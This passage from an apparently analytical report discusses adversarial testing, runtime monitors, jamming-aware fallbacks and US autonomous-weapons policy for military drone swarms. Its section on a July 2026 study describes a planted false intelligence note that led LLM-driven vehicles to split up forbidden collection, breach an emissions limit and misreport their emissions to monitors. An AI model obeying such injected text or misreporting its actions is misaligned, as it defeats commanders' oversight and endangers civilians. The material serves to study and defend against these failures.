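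Aggressive tests need protection against accidents. The department's guidebook covers runtime assurance, in which simple, predictable software monitors the autonomy and takes control if it approaches a limit. Testers can then explore dangerous behaviour and recover the drone for the next run. The department warns that the limits are hard to define and that the extra software must also be verified. Each takeover should count as a failure of the autonomy in the test results, so a swarm that finishes 50 missions but needs a takeover in 30 of them has completed only 20 by itself.

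### Too few jammers and too many permits

A live trial is the only stage in which real signals reach real antennas, so it can expose faults that nobody modelled. It is also slow and expensive, and 20 clean flights would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. Range staff must also be able to record what happened. DOT&E reports that position data varies in quality between ranges, and even between aircraft in one test, and that open-air ranges lack enough instruments to reconstruct all the radio signals present. If a swarm loses its way in such a test, testers may be unable to tell whether the jammer caused it.

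Equipment that can stand in for the opponent's is scarce too. DOT&E found that no American test range had enough jammers, or enough kinds of them, to imitate what a comparably equipped enemy would use against radar, GPS and data links. Tests that jam or spoof GPS at several ranges at once are hard to arrange often, sometimes because of civil aviation rules. Testing with whatever equipment is available may give misleading results. The US Navy, for example, tests torpedoes against American countermeasures, which work differently from foreign ones. Similarly, a swarm that resists its own army's jammer may have learned to resist only that jammer.

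Small companies have even less access. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, ran a four-day trial near Fort Wainwright in Alaska in late June 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*). Five companies brought drones and radios to test them against jamming of their navigation and control links. Most of the companies' systems had never flown outside a laboratory. Several struggled at first to keep hold of targets and follow routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature. Flights without jamming on the same day would help to separate these causes.

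DIU officials also wanted to see whether a company whose system failed could return the next day with a better solution, and several companies made progress. This is a sensible way to develop equipment quickly, but the jamming team should also have a night to change its methods after each repair. Otherwise, as in Go, the trial tests the repair only against the problem that prompted it.

In the summer of 2025, DIU set up a task force called the Range Strike Group to make realistic testing easier to arrange. One of its early jobs was to list the approvals needed for tests that interfere with GPS or communications. Those approvals can involve the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission. The group was still defining the problem when Albon reported on it in July. Trent Emeneker, who leads several of DIU's autonomy projects, wanted engineers to work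 alongside troops and test in the field "all the time".

### Continuous testing and independent testers

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense similarly recommends continuous testing, in which one team tests early and often, learns from each result and continues throughout the system's life. It also recommends red teaming after the armed forces have accepted a system, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. It acknowledges that contracts may not provide for this and current policy does not always support it.

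For adversarial testing, the department recommends repeated attacks with varied methods, realistic simulated opponents and checks on each layer of defence. It warns that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats. This advice is reasonable, but the section on adversarial testing sets no minimum effort or rule for when to stop, so a programme could follow it with three days of attacks or three months. The guidebook is also guidance rather than a directive, so citing it alone in an assurance case gives little evidence of how thoroughly testers attacked the system.

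A single continuous red team knows the swarm well, but after two years it is likely to have habits and friends among the developers. A programme can keep that team and still bring in outsiders for the fresh attack after a major repair.

Independent reviewers have become scarcer inside the Pentagon. In its report for fiscal 2024, DOT&E called for more hiring and training across the test organisations, particularly in software and artificial intelligence. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead ordered DOT&E to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, saying some of its work was redundant. The armed services still have their own agencies to test swarms, but DOT&E's staff review test plans and question their assumptions about the enemy. With half as many people, DOT&E will probably have to review fewer programmes or review them less closely. This makes it more important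 for programmes to publish how much effort they put into searching for failures, in a form that others can check.

### Trials in which the opponent could adapt

The hardest public tests of swarms have been games between swarms. In 2017, cadets from three American service academies flew up to 25 drones a side in a contest organised by DARPA, and scored points with simulated hits. Each team wrote its own tactics to beat the others, so opponents were free to adapt within the rules. However, the results of such a game depend on how it is scored. If the game counts every well-aimed shot as a hit but the real weapon would hit with only 40% of them, a swarm will need, on average, two and a half times as many shots per hit in battle as in the game.

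The exercise in Germany mentioned earlier, in which an observer scored kills by piloted drones, also had human opponents. We can learn more from it about drone operators and armoured vehicles than about swarms.

In the British eight-drone trial, reported in September 2026, Dstl and its partners tested whether two systems, one by BlueBear and the other by a group of companies under Applied Intuition, could complete representative battlefield tasks. The Army has since experimented with the resulting test bed. Dstl calls the environment realistic but does not mention an opposing force, so the trial provides no public evidence of how the swarm copes with one. Testing basic tasks first is reasonable, since there is little point in attacking a swarm that can't yet do its job. The Army plans more trials in 2026 and 2027, and an opposing team would be useful in them.

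Lockheed Martin demonstrated its Coordinated Autonomous Remote Intercept system against an opposing swarm at the T-REX exercise in September 2026. According to Mediafax, the company claims that the defensive drones kept their barrier in place even when some temporarily lost their connection. The attackers changed course, but Mediafax does not report who chose the changes or whether the attackers had studied the barrier beforehand. If Lockheed Martin's engineers planned the attackers' routes, the opposing swarm was not free to adapt. The company also has an interest in the result, and Mediafax does not give the number of runs or failures.

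| Trial | Opponent | Free to adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Service academies, 2017 | Another team's swarm | Yes, within the rules |
| DIU in Alaska, 2025 | Jammers | Not reported |
| British Army, 2026 | None described | No evidence of an opponent |
| Lockheed Martin, 2026 | A swarm that changed course | Not reported |

An organiser could make any of these trials harder at modest cost. The opposing team would receive one of the swarm's drones a month beforehand, choose its own tactics, see the result of each run and be able to change its plan every night. It would also get a bonus for each new way it finds to make the swarm fail.

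## Monitoring in operation and choosing safe fallbacks

Even a thorough search for failures will miss some, so a swarm in operation needs software that limits the harm when something goes wrong. The runtime assurance that protects drones in aggressive trials can also protect them in operation. But an opponent there may deliberately trigger anything that makes the swarm break off its mission.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

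In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Software called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce the four parts of a common design called Simplex. A primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. A monitor compares the aircraft's state with specified limits. A backup controller can perform one or a few simple manoeuvres. A switching rule determines which controller flies the aircraft.

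Suppose a drone must never cross the northern edge of its search area. Several times a second, its software does the following:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the drone by the next check.
3. The monitor works out whether the backup controller could still stop the drone before the edge from there.
4. If it could, the drone obeys the primary controller. If not, the backup takes over.

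The third step is necessary because a drone can be inside the edge and still be certain to cross it. A drone that is d metres from the edge and can brake at a metres per second squared has to keep its speed v below

v = √(2ad)

With braking of 5 metres per second squared, this gives 20 metres per second at a distance of 40 metres, but only 10 metres per second at 10 metres.

If the drone starts in a state from which the backup can stop it before the edge, and every permitted command leaves it in another such state, it never crosses the edge. This proof of safety doesn't depend on what the primary controller does, so it still holds if an opponent has deceived that controller, as long as the monitor and backup still work and have correct information. Developers can also retrain the primary controller without repeating the proof.

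The backup controller needs a safe state to aim for. A multi-rotor drone can hover or land, while a fixed-wing one can fly in circles. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that engineers don't have to prove the backup controller safe in advance, because the software can check each plan it proposes and keep the last one that passed. In the paper's case studies, this prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

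The switching rule must also define when the primary controller takes over again. If control returns as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Engineers can prevent this by latching the switch, so that the backup stays in control until the drone meets a separate condition. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

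A drone may have several monitors whose backups conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so it might fly into forbidden airspace to avoid hitting the ground. An opponent could create such a conflict by approaching a drone that is already near the edge of its permitted area. Testers should therefore trip monitors in pairs as well as one at a time.

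### What the proof needs from sensors and timing

The proof concerns a model of the drone, and real drones differ from their models. Suppose the drone has a top speed of 20 metres per second, its measured position can be wrong by 10 metres, and half a second can pass between a measurement and the start of braking. The distance it needs at top speed is then

20² / (2 × 5) + 20 × 0.5 + 10 = 60 metres

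instead of 40. The assurance case should state each of these figures and give evidence for it under bad conditions, such as braking with a heavy load and a tailwind.

Spoofing can falsify the position figure. If a counterfeit satellite signal makes the drone appear 60 metres further from the edge than it is, the monitor starts the braking manoeuvre when the drone is already at the edge. The drone stops 50 metres past the edge, but its log records a stop 10 metres inside it. The monitor and backup worked correctly, but the proof no longer applied because the position was false. The monitor therefore needs a position source that an opponent can't spoof at the same time as the primary controller's.

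Software can also check its own inputs. Hobbs and colleagues mention looking for missing "heartbeat" signals from components and for values outside a reasonable range, but a false reading that drifts slowly would pass both checks. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a system it relies on has failed. That rule makes sense in a fighter because the pilot is usually conscious, but on a drone it could let an opponent turn off the protection by making a sensor appear broken.

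Designers can compensate for uncertainty by making the monitor more cautious, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that some quick checks become too conservative when the calculations behind them are restrictive. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots switch it off. Its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to getting pilots to accept the system.

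### When every drone obeys its limits

A correct monitor on every drone can still miss a violation by the swarm. Suppose that, to stay hard to detect, four drones may transmit no more than 900 bytes in total in a given period, and each has its own limit of 500 bytes. If each transmits 300 bytes, all four monitors correctly report compliance, but the swarm has transmitted 1,200 bytes.

A limit of 225 bytes per drone would prevent this. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) develops a similar idea into contracts, in which each component guarantees something as long as the others meet their own guarantees. Together, the contracts imply a rule for the whole system. But a fixed limit per drone wastes capacity, because a drone that needs to send 400 bytes cannot, even if the other three are silent. It also fails if a captured drone ignores its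 contract. Other rules are harder to divide among drones. For example, no drone can tell whether more than two drones are over a village unless it knows where the others are.

Checking such rules takes a monitor for the whole mission. It needs reports from every drone, which gives an opponent something to jam.

### The July 2026 study

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (July 2026) tested a monitor of this kind on a simulated reconnaissance swarm of three aircraft and one ground vehicle. On each vehicle, a large language model turned the commander's orders into structured actions, and conventional software flew or drove the vehicle. The orders were to observe two sectors, stay out of a sensitive zone, and not assemble a full intelligence profile of a particular facility without approval.

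The simulated opponent planted a false intelligence note, which one aircraft retrieved during the mission. The language models treated it as guidance and split the work of collecting the forbidden profile among the vehicles. One collected coordinates, another took pictures, and the other two gathered details of communications equipment and access routes. Each vehicle had permission for its own part, but the swarm broke three rules by collecting the whole profile, exceeding its limit on radio emissions and entering the sensitive zone without authorisation. The note worked much like the deceptive signs described earlier.

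The monitoring had three levels. Each vehicle checked its own behaviour, a coordinator combined reports from a group of vehicles, and a mission monitor combined the reports from all groups. The reports carried identifiers that showed when any were missing. The mission monitor also had its own clock, so it could detect when a vehicle had gone too long without reporting. It reported a violation if it had evidence of one, even if other reports were missing. If it found no violation but some evidence was missing, it returned "unknown".

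The researchers ran the mission without faults, then with one report of imagery missing, and then with one aircraft jammed into silence. They compared three kinds of monitoring:

| Monitoring | Violations found, no fault | Violations found, report missing | Violations found, aircraft jammed | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle separately | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Central, ignoring gaps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
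| Central, tracking gaps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, 1 unknown | 1 of 3, 2 unknown | 0 |

Both central monitors found six of the nine violations, but the one that tracked gaps answered "unknown" for the other three instead of reporting to the commander that all was well. Removing the check for gaps made this monitor miss the lost report, and removing the clock made it miss the effects of jamming.

The clock needs a limit on how long silence can last before the monitor reports it. A longer limit reduces false reports but delays the detection of jamming. In 300 simulated missions with unreliable communications, a two-second limit produced about 2.9 false reports of silence per mission, and a five-second limit produced 0.5. A ten-second limit produced none, but the monitor took about nine seconds to detect jamming. An opponent could cause more false reports by interrupting the radio for slightly longer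 than the limit.

The simulation's main results come from a simple model of movement and a few chosen faults, and the researchers warn against reading its clean scores as accuracy in real operations. They compared the monitor's verdicts with those it gave when running without faults, so the test shows whether missing messages changed the verdicts, but not whether the rules were right. A patient opponent could also avoid detection by spreading the collection over several missions.

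The study's most important assumption is that vehicles report their own actions truthfully, even when the note has misled their language models. In one exploratory test, the vehicles reported emitting a total of 800 bytes, below the limit of 900, but an independent receiver measured 1,200. This result is encouraging, but the check requires a receiver that the opponent has neither captured nor spoofed.

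### Why a monitor must be able to answer "unknown"

*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, proved a limit on monitoring when an opponent can suppress messages. For many rules, no monitor can then meet all three of these requirements: always answer by a deadline, never return "unknown" and never be wrong.

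Suppose that in one mission, four drones collect all four parts of the forbidden profile, but the opponent jams the fourth drone's report. In a second mission, the fourth drone collects nothing and sends nothing. The monitor receives the same three reports in both missions, so it must give the same answer. "Violation" is wrong for the second mission, and "no violation" is wrong for the first.

The result does not apply if one drone holds all the evidence, if the monitor can wait indefinitely, or if messages always arrive within a known time. Designers often rely on the last assumption in peacetime, but a jammer can make it false.

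Kekatos and colleagues also found a weakness in the system from the July study, in which coordinators numbered the reports. If an opponent destroyed a coordinator before it had forwarded all its reports, the replacement started a new sequence, so the numbering had no gap to reveal the lost reports. In simulation, the monitor then gave a false all-clear for 22 time steps, the rest of the mission. When each drone numbered its own reports instead, the false all-clear lasted seven steps. To eliminate it, the monitor had to give the time up to which its evidence was complete, which was on average 4.3 steps behind the present.

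A verdict would then read "no violation up to 14:02". If jamming continues, the verdict stays true but becomes less useful every minute, so the operator's display should prominently show how old the verdict is.

This bookkeeping needs little radio capacity. In one test, each drone sent 364 bytes per reporting period, including a 24-byte summary that let the monitor detect missing reports. Leaving out the summary cut traffic by less than 7% but caused false all-clears in 25 of 72 checks. Even with all reports and summaries enabled, the monitor returned "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks in a set of runs that included a lost report and a jammed drone. Like the July study, these tests assumed honest drones.

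### The fallback as a target

When the monitor returns an "unknown" verdict, it would be better to restrict only the actions that the missing evidence concerns than to send the swarm home. If the swarm always went home, an opponent could stop the mission by suppressing a report. For example, if the monitor can't tell whether the swarm has collected a forbidden profile, the drones could withhold the intelligence they have gathered and continue to search.

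The same problem affects simpler fallbacks. Suppose a swarm returns home whenever it loses its link to the operator. False alarms stop 2% of missions, and an opponent can cut the link in 40%. If these are independent, the share of missions that continue is

0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588

or about 59%. In trials without an opponent, it would be 98%. Eliminating every false alarm would raise the 59% only to 60%. If the swarm could instead carry on safely through half of the cuts, the share would rise to

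0.98 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5) = 0.784

or about 78%. One way to do this is to wait a minute before going home, which lets short interruptions pass and forces the opponent to transmit for longer. This makes the jammer easier to find.

Designers also have to decide whether the return-home fallback should latch, meaning that it stays in force after the link recovers. If it does, a brief burst of jamming can end the whole mission. If the swarm instead turns back towards the target whenever the link returns, an opponent can switch the jammer on and off until the batteries run down. A possible compromise is to resume the mission only after the link has been steady for 30 seconds, and to limit how many times the swarm can resume.

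The swarm also needs a rule for when only some drones lose their links. Suppose the opponent has a 5% chance of cutting each drone's link, independently of the others. If all 20 drones go home when any one loses its link, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that the whole swarm goes home. Sending home only the affected drones avoids recalling the rest, but the remaining drones must still be able to do the job safely.

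A simple fallback, such as returning home when the communications link fails, is easy to verify, but an opponent who predicts the route can wait along it. An opponent who jams the link may also feed the drones false positions to send them somewhere else. Testers should therefore attack the swarm after it has switched to its fallback, when some of its usual defences may be inactive.

### Five choices after losing the link

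No fallback is safest in every respect. The table gives rough judgements for a swarm of armed multi-rotor drones, and different terrain or a different mission could change them:

| Choice | Risk to civilians | Risk of capture | Loss of mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Low if the route avoids people and navigation works | Moderate; the route may also reveal the launch site | High, but the drones can fly again |
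| Hold | Low at first, higher as batteries run down | Moderate to high, because the drones stay in one area | Low if the link returns soon |
| Land | Low in an empty field, high in a town | High | High |
| Continue without weapons | Fairly low, though a drone can still crash | Moderate | Moderate; the swarm can search but not strike |
| Continue as ordered | Highest if the situation has changed | Moderate | Lowest |

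Returning home is a natural choice when the swarm's navigation is still reliable. If the swarm has also lost satellite positioning, a drone with an uncertain inertial estimate may be more dangerous flying home than holding over empty ground.

Holding gives the operators time, but only as much as the batteries allow. A drone with 30 minutes of power that needs 12 minutes to get home and keeps 3 in reserve can hold for 15. An opponent who jams it for 15 minutes still stops the mission.

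Whether landing is a safe fallback depends on what is underneath the drones. TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* describes a light show with 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical fault, as many as 440 attempted emergency landings in the Yarra River, and almost 350 ended up in the water. Nobody was hurt. An emergency landing can make sense for one drone in trouble, but it went badly when hundreds attempted it over a river. In war, the opponent may also be able to choose where the swarm loses the link and have people ready there to collect the drones.

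A reconnaissance mission keeps much of its value if the drones continue with their weapons locked. This fallback requires a reliable lock that neither the primary controller nor a false message can release. A drone that attacks by crashing into its target has no separate weapon to lock, so the monitor would have to keep it a safe distance from people and vehicles.

Designers can combine fallbacks. A swarm might hold for two minutes, continue unarmed if the link does not return, and go home when its batteries reach a set level. Each step needs its own evidence. Each transition does too, because drones that lose the link at different times will change behaviour at different times.

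### What an operator can still see and stop

Jamming affects receivers, so its effect on supervision depends on where the jammer is. A jammer near the swarm may stop the drones from receiving orders while their reports still reach a distant operator, who can then see a mistake but not prevent it. If the jammer is near the operator, the drones may still receive a stop command, but the operator may not know that they need one. A display that shows only "connected" or "disconnected" does not distinguish between these cases.

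When some capacity remains, the operator should use it for the most important messages. A short status report or a stop command can get through on a link far too poor for video. But old information can mislead the operator. If a drone flies at 20 metres per second, a 30-second-old position report may be wrong by 600 metres, and a targeted lorry that was isolated may now be next to a bus.

The operator can't rely on a stop command alone, because the opponent may block it. It is safer if the swarm's permission to use weapons expires unless the operator renews it. Jamming then makes the permission lapse instead of leaving an armed swarm out of control. Renewals need authentication just as stop commands do, because a forged renewal could extend the permission.

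### Does ending the engagement hand the opponent a veto?

The argument for having a swarm end an engagement when it loses contact is that permission to attack depends on circumstances, and without contact nobody can withdraw it if civilians arrive or soldiers surrender. Jamming is also evidence that an opponent is active nearby, which makes it a bad time to rely more on the swarm's own assessment of the situation.

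Their critics reply that this lets the opponent stop an attack by jamming the link. A cheap jammer could protect a valuable target from an expensive swarm, and opponents would soon learn to switch one on whenever they heard drones. One reason for giving drones autonomy is to let them work without a link, so a swarm that stops whenever it loses contact gives up much of that advantage. Ending an attack can also endanger people, for example if the target is a launcher about to fire on a town.

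Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly permission goes out of date. Suppose civilians have a 1% chance of entering a target area in any given minute. The chance that at least one has arrived is about 2% two minutes after an operator last checked, and about 18% after 20 minutes. Permission is therefore much more likely to still be valid for a strike on a fixed radar seconds after losing the link than for a search for moving vehicles half an hour later.

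This suggests a middle course. Before launch, a commander could permit the swarm to complete an attack on a target that a person has already approved, within a small area and for two minutes after the last contact. After that, it would continue unarmed or go home. The opponent could still prevent later strikes by jamming, but not those that the swarm can complete within two minutes, and it would not automatically stop the search. (The US directive on autonomous weapons has its own rule on ending engagements.)

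The 1% figure covers only chance arrivals, however. An opponent who knows the two-minute rule could jam the link and then replace the approved target with a decoy or a civilian vehicle when nobody can call off the attack. Testers should have the red team change the scene immediately after cutting the link, and measure how often the swarm still attacks. If it often does, the case for stopping as soon as the link is lost becomes much stronger, even though this would let an opponent block attacks by jamming.

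## Deciding whether to field the swarm, and when to test again

Tests can only support a finding that a swarm is ready for a particular job, against a given opponent, until a set date such as the end of June, although commanders usually want a simple yes or no. The approval should therefore state these conditions, briefly enough that the person who signs it will read them all.

### One page for the person who signs

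The person deciding whether to field the swarm needs a page that states the claim, the threat model and the evidence, including how hard the red team searched for failures. The page should also list any unrepaired failures, the limits on where and when commanders may use the swarm and against what, and the events that would end the approval early. The unrepaired failures are the most likely to be lost when developers summarize the results and someone else shortens the summary. For example, an attack that worked in a third of runs can become a remark about "challenging conditions".

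For the swarm that searches a wood, the page might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Twenty unarmed drones search ten square kilometres of woodland within an hour. They miss a column of vehicles in at most 5% of missions, and no drone leaves the area |
| Opponent | Has one jammer and ordinary decoys, and has not studied a captured drone |
| Evidence | 11 misses in 400 simulated missions and 1 in 40 flights, all against such an opponent; no drone left the area; 60 working days of attacks by a red team |
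| Unrepaired failures | An attack based on a captured drone made the swarm miss the column in 35% of 200 runs, and was still improving. The swarm wrongly expels about one loyal drone per mission |
| Limits | Two named forests; wind below 8 metres per second; no houses within a kilometre; pictures go to an analyst and never straight to a weapon; approval ends on 30 June |
| Approval ends early if | A drone goes missing and nobody can confirm its destruction; the recognition software changes; the swarm misses three columns in 20 searches |

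The evidence only just supports the 5% claim. Eleven misses in 400 simulated missions give a 95% upper bound on the miss rate of about 4.5%, but one miss in 40 flights gives about 11%. The claim therefore depends on the simulator, and an officer who distrusts it has evidence only that the miss rate is below about 11%.

The graded claims for this swarm also included one that the search would fail in at most 20% of missions against a prepared opponent. The red team made it fail in 35% of 200 runs, which rules out that claim because chance alone is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. The developers can repair the flaw and test the swarm against a fresh attack, or they can narrow their claims. In this example, they drop the claim about a prepared opponent.

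The limit of three misses is a compromise. If the swarm really misses 5% of columns, it will miss three or more out of 20 by chance about 8% of the time. If the enemy has learned the 35% attack, the swarm will miss that many about 99% of the time. A limit of two misses would detect the attack sooner, but would raise the false alarm rate from about 8% to 26%.

Any such limit works only if somebody finds out about the misses. A swarm that decoys have lured away may report that an occupied wood is empty, and that report looks the same as a correct one. Staff therefore have to compare the swarm's reports with what patrols and other aircraft found.

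### What changes when the swarm is armed

The same recognition error is far more serious once the drones carry weapons. Suppose the swarm mistakes 0.5% of civilian vehicles for enemy ones and sees 200 civilian vehicles on a typical mission. It would then make one such mistake per mission on average. In the reconnaissance swarm, the mistake means an analyst looks at an extra picture, but an armed swarm that chooses its own targets could attack civilians on a typical mission.

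To bring this down to one mistake in 100 missions, the error rate per vehicle would have to fall to

0.01 / 200 = 0.00005

or 0.005%. By the rule of three divided by the number of clean runs, showing this would take about 60,000 independent encounters without an error, and even those would cover only civilian vehicles that nobody had disguised. A person who approves each target can catch many of the mistakes. But a decoy good enough to deceive people as well as software will get past both.

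The approval page therefore needs a separate claim about wrongful attacks, with its own evidence. It should also state who may approve a target, how long permission lasts after the link fails, and what locks the weapons when that permission expires. For the reconnaissance swarm, the only claim about an opponent inside the network was that no drone would leave the area. Approving an armed swarm also requires evidence that no false message can release a weapon.

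An opponent may also try to make the swarm strike civilians. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth that foreign adversaries could deliberately trigger incidents with hastily fielded weapons. If a swarm struck an ally's civilians, the United States might lose its bases or overflight rights in that country. The opponent would then have succeeded even if the swarm had flown perfectly. A red team whose only task was to protect a convoy would never look for ways to cause such a strike.

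### Which swarms the American directive covers

In the United States, armed swarms fall under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but excludes unarmed platforms, so the woodland swarm would not need approval under it. The exclusion understandably spares camera drones a review by three senior officials, but a reconnaissance swarm that sends coordinates straight to a gun battery can contribute to a wrongful attack just as an armed one can.

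CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Much of what links the camera to the gun would then come under review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions instead. Until the definitions change, a limit like the one in the example, where pictures go only to an analyst, has to come from whoever approves the swarm.

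For armed swarms, much depends on who selects the targets. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

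If an operator marks four lorries at a river crossing and the swarm works out which drone attacks which lorry, the swarm is probably semi-autonomous, even though no person assigned the individual drones. If the operator instead tells it to attack any rocket launcher in a valley, it is autonomous. The hardware and nearly all of the software could be identical in both cases.

The word "intended" matters if an opponent interferes. If a semi-autonomous swarm loses sight of the four lorries and locks on to a passing bus, it has attacked something nobody selected, but it is still classified as semi-autonomous because its designers never intended that. The classification therefore describes the swarm's design and gives no evidence of how the swarm behaves when somebody swaps the target.

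### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The directive was first issued in November 2012. FAS reported at the time that its guidelines aimed to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and that the directive listed enemy cyber attacks among the causes. The 2023 version also lists jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes. A programme therefore has to include failures caused by the enemy in its figures.

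The most important change for assurance is to the standard of proof. In 2012, testing, training and doctrine had to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries". Since 2023, they have had to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so against adaptive adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

The older wording asked for a guarantee that no amount of testing can give against an opponent who is free to think. "Sufficient confidence" at least describes what tests provide, but the directive gives no figure for it. It makes one official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself. Two reviewers could therefore apply the same sentence to the same results and disagree without either being wrong.

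The added words about countermeasures limit which enemy actions a weapon has to withstand. Some limit is necessary, just as a bridge needs a posted load. But a contractor can call an inconvenient attack impracticable, and the directive gives no test for settling the dispute, which a written and dated threat model would provide.

The testing section of the 2023 directive still uses the older language, referring to tests "to ensure" that weapons function against adaptive adversaries, without the added words. A cautious programme would plan its tests to meet that section and claim no more than sufficient confidence afterwards.

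Commentators mostly treated the 2023 changes as small. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the update, called them "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. Lawfare also saw them more as an effort at clarity than a change of substance. That seems right for most of the text. For example, the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator", while the new one refers to an "operator", whom the glossary defines as a person. The change from "ensure" is also a small change in wording, but it alters what an assurance case has to show.

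As mentioned earlier, the directive also requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Under this rule, losing the link does not by itself require a swarm to end an attack. A swarm permitted to finish a strike within two minutes could do so while jammed, but would have to stop when the two minutes ran out, because no operator could extend them.

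### Senior review and its exemptions

Autonomous weapons generally need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the design. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in the review. At this second review, the officials must verify, among other things, that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, and that somebody will monitor it in use.

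Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) in urgent or saturation attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, which might include some jammers.

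A swarm that intercepts drones over a base could well qualify for this exemption, provided that an operator can step in before it does unacceptable damage. The exemption makes sense when 50 drones are approaching and the three officials are unavailable. But an operator has the least time to supervise during a saturation attack, and an enemy can choose how many drones to send. Testers should find the number of attacking drones at which supervision fails and put it on the approval page.

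Exempt weapons still need testing. The directive's testing section applies however the department buys a weapon, and it requires analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, which is most of the difficulty in assuring a swarm. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The testing section still applies under that waiver, but senior officials no longer check whether the testing was adequate.

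Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so substantially that the old approval no longer covers it. This is the directive's most useful provision for dealing with an adaptive opponent, because it means that a change in the enemy can take a modified weapon outside the scope of its approval. A careful programme would apply the same reasoning to an unmodified swarm.

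Evaluators can tell whether countermeasures differ substantially from those expected only if someone wrote down the expectations. An approval that specifies only "electronic attack" covers every new jammer. If it instead specifies an opponent with two jammers, six decoys and no valid keys, a forged message that the swarm accepts is clearly not covered.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The 2023 text may not be the latest. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear from public reporting whether the department issued an update, so anyone building an assurance case should find out which version applies before relying on the clauses above.

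The memorandum requires agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure through testing that AI is reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended conditions. It ordered officials to submit standard testing methods within 120 days and called for plans for an AI test range, if there is money for one. It does not specify what should happen to the clauses on adaptive adversaries or countermeasures, and those are the ones to look for in any new version.

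Gallego sent his letter a week after the memorandum, with six questions to be answered by 26 June. One was how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. Others were about safeguards against friendly fire, the protection of civilians in host countries and what the department had told its allies. He had not received a reply by mid-June, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

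A defence official told NOTUS the directive maintains that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not an operator in the loop, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Horowitz was less worried than Gallego about the revision because he expects armed forces to want weapons that work, but he saw an opening for Congress to put human judgement into law.

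### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Much of the text follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

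The repository could be particularly valuable for swarms, because a decoy that fools one unit's drones will probably fool another unit's. The requirement for manual control is harder to meet because an opponent can cut off that control by jamming, so a test without jamming would show little about whether the swarm would comply in battle.

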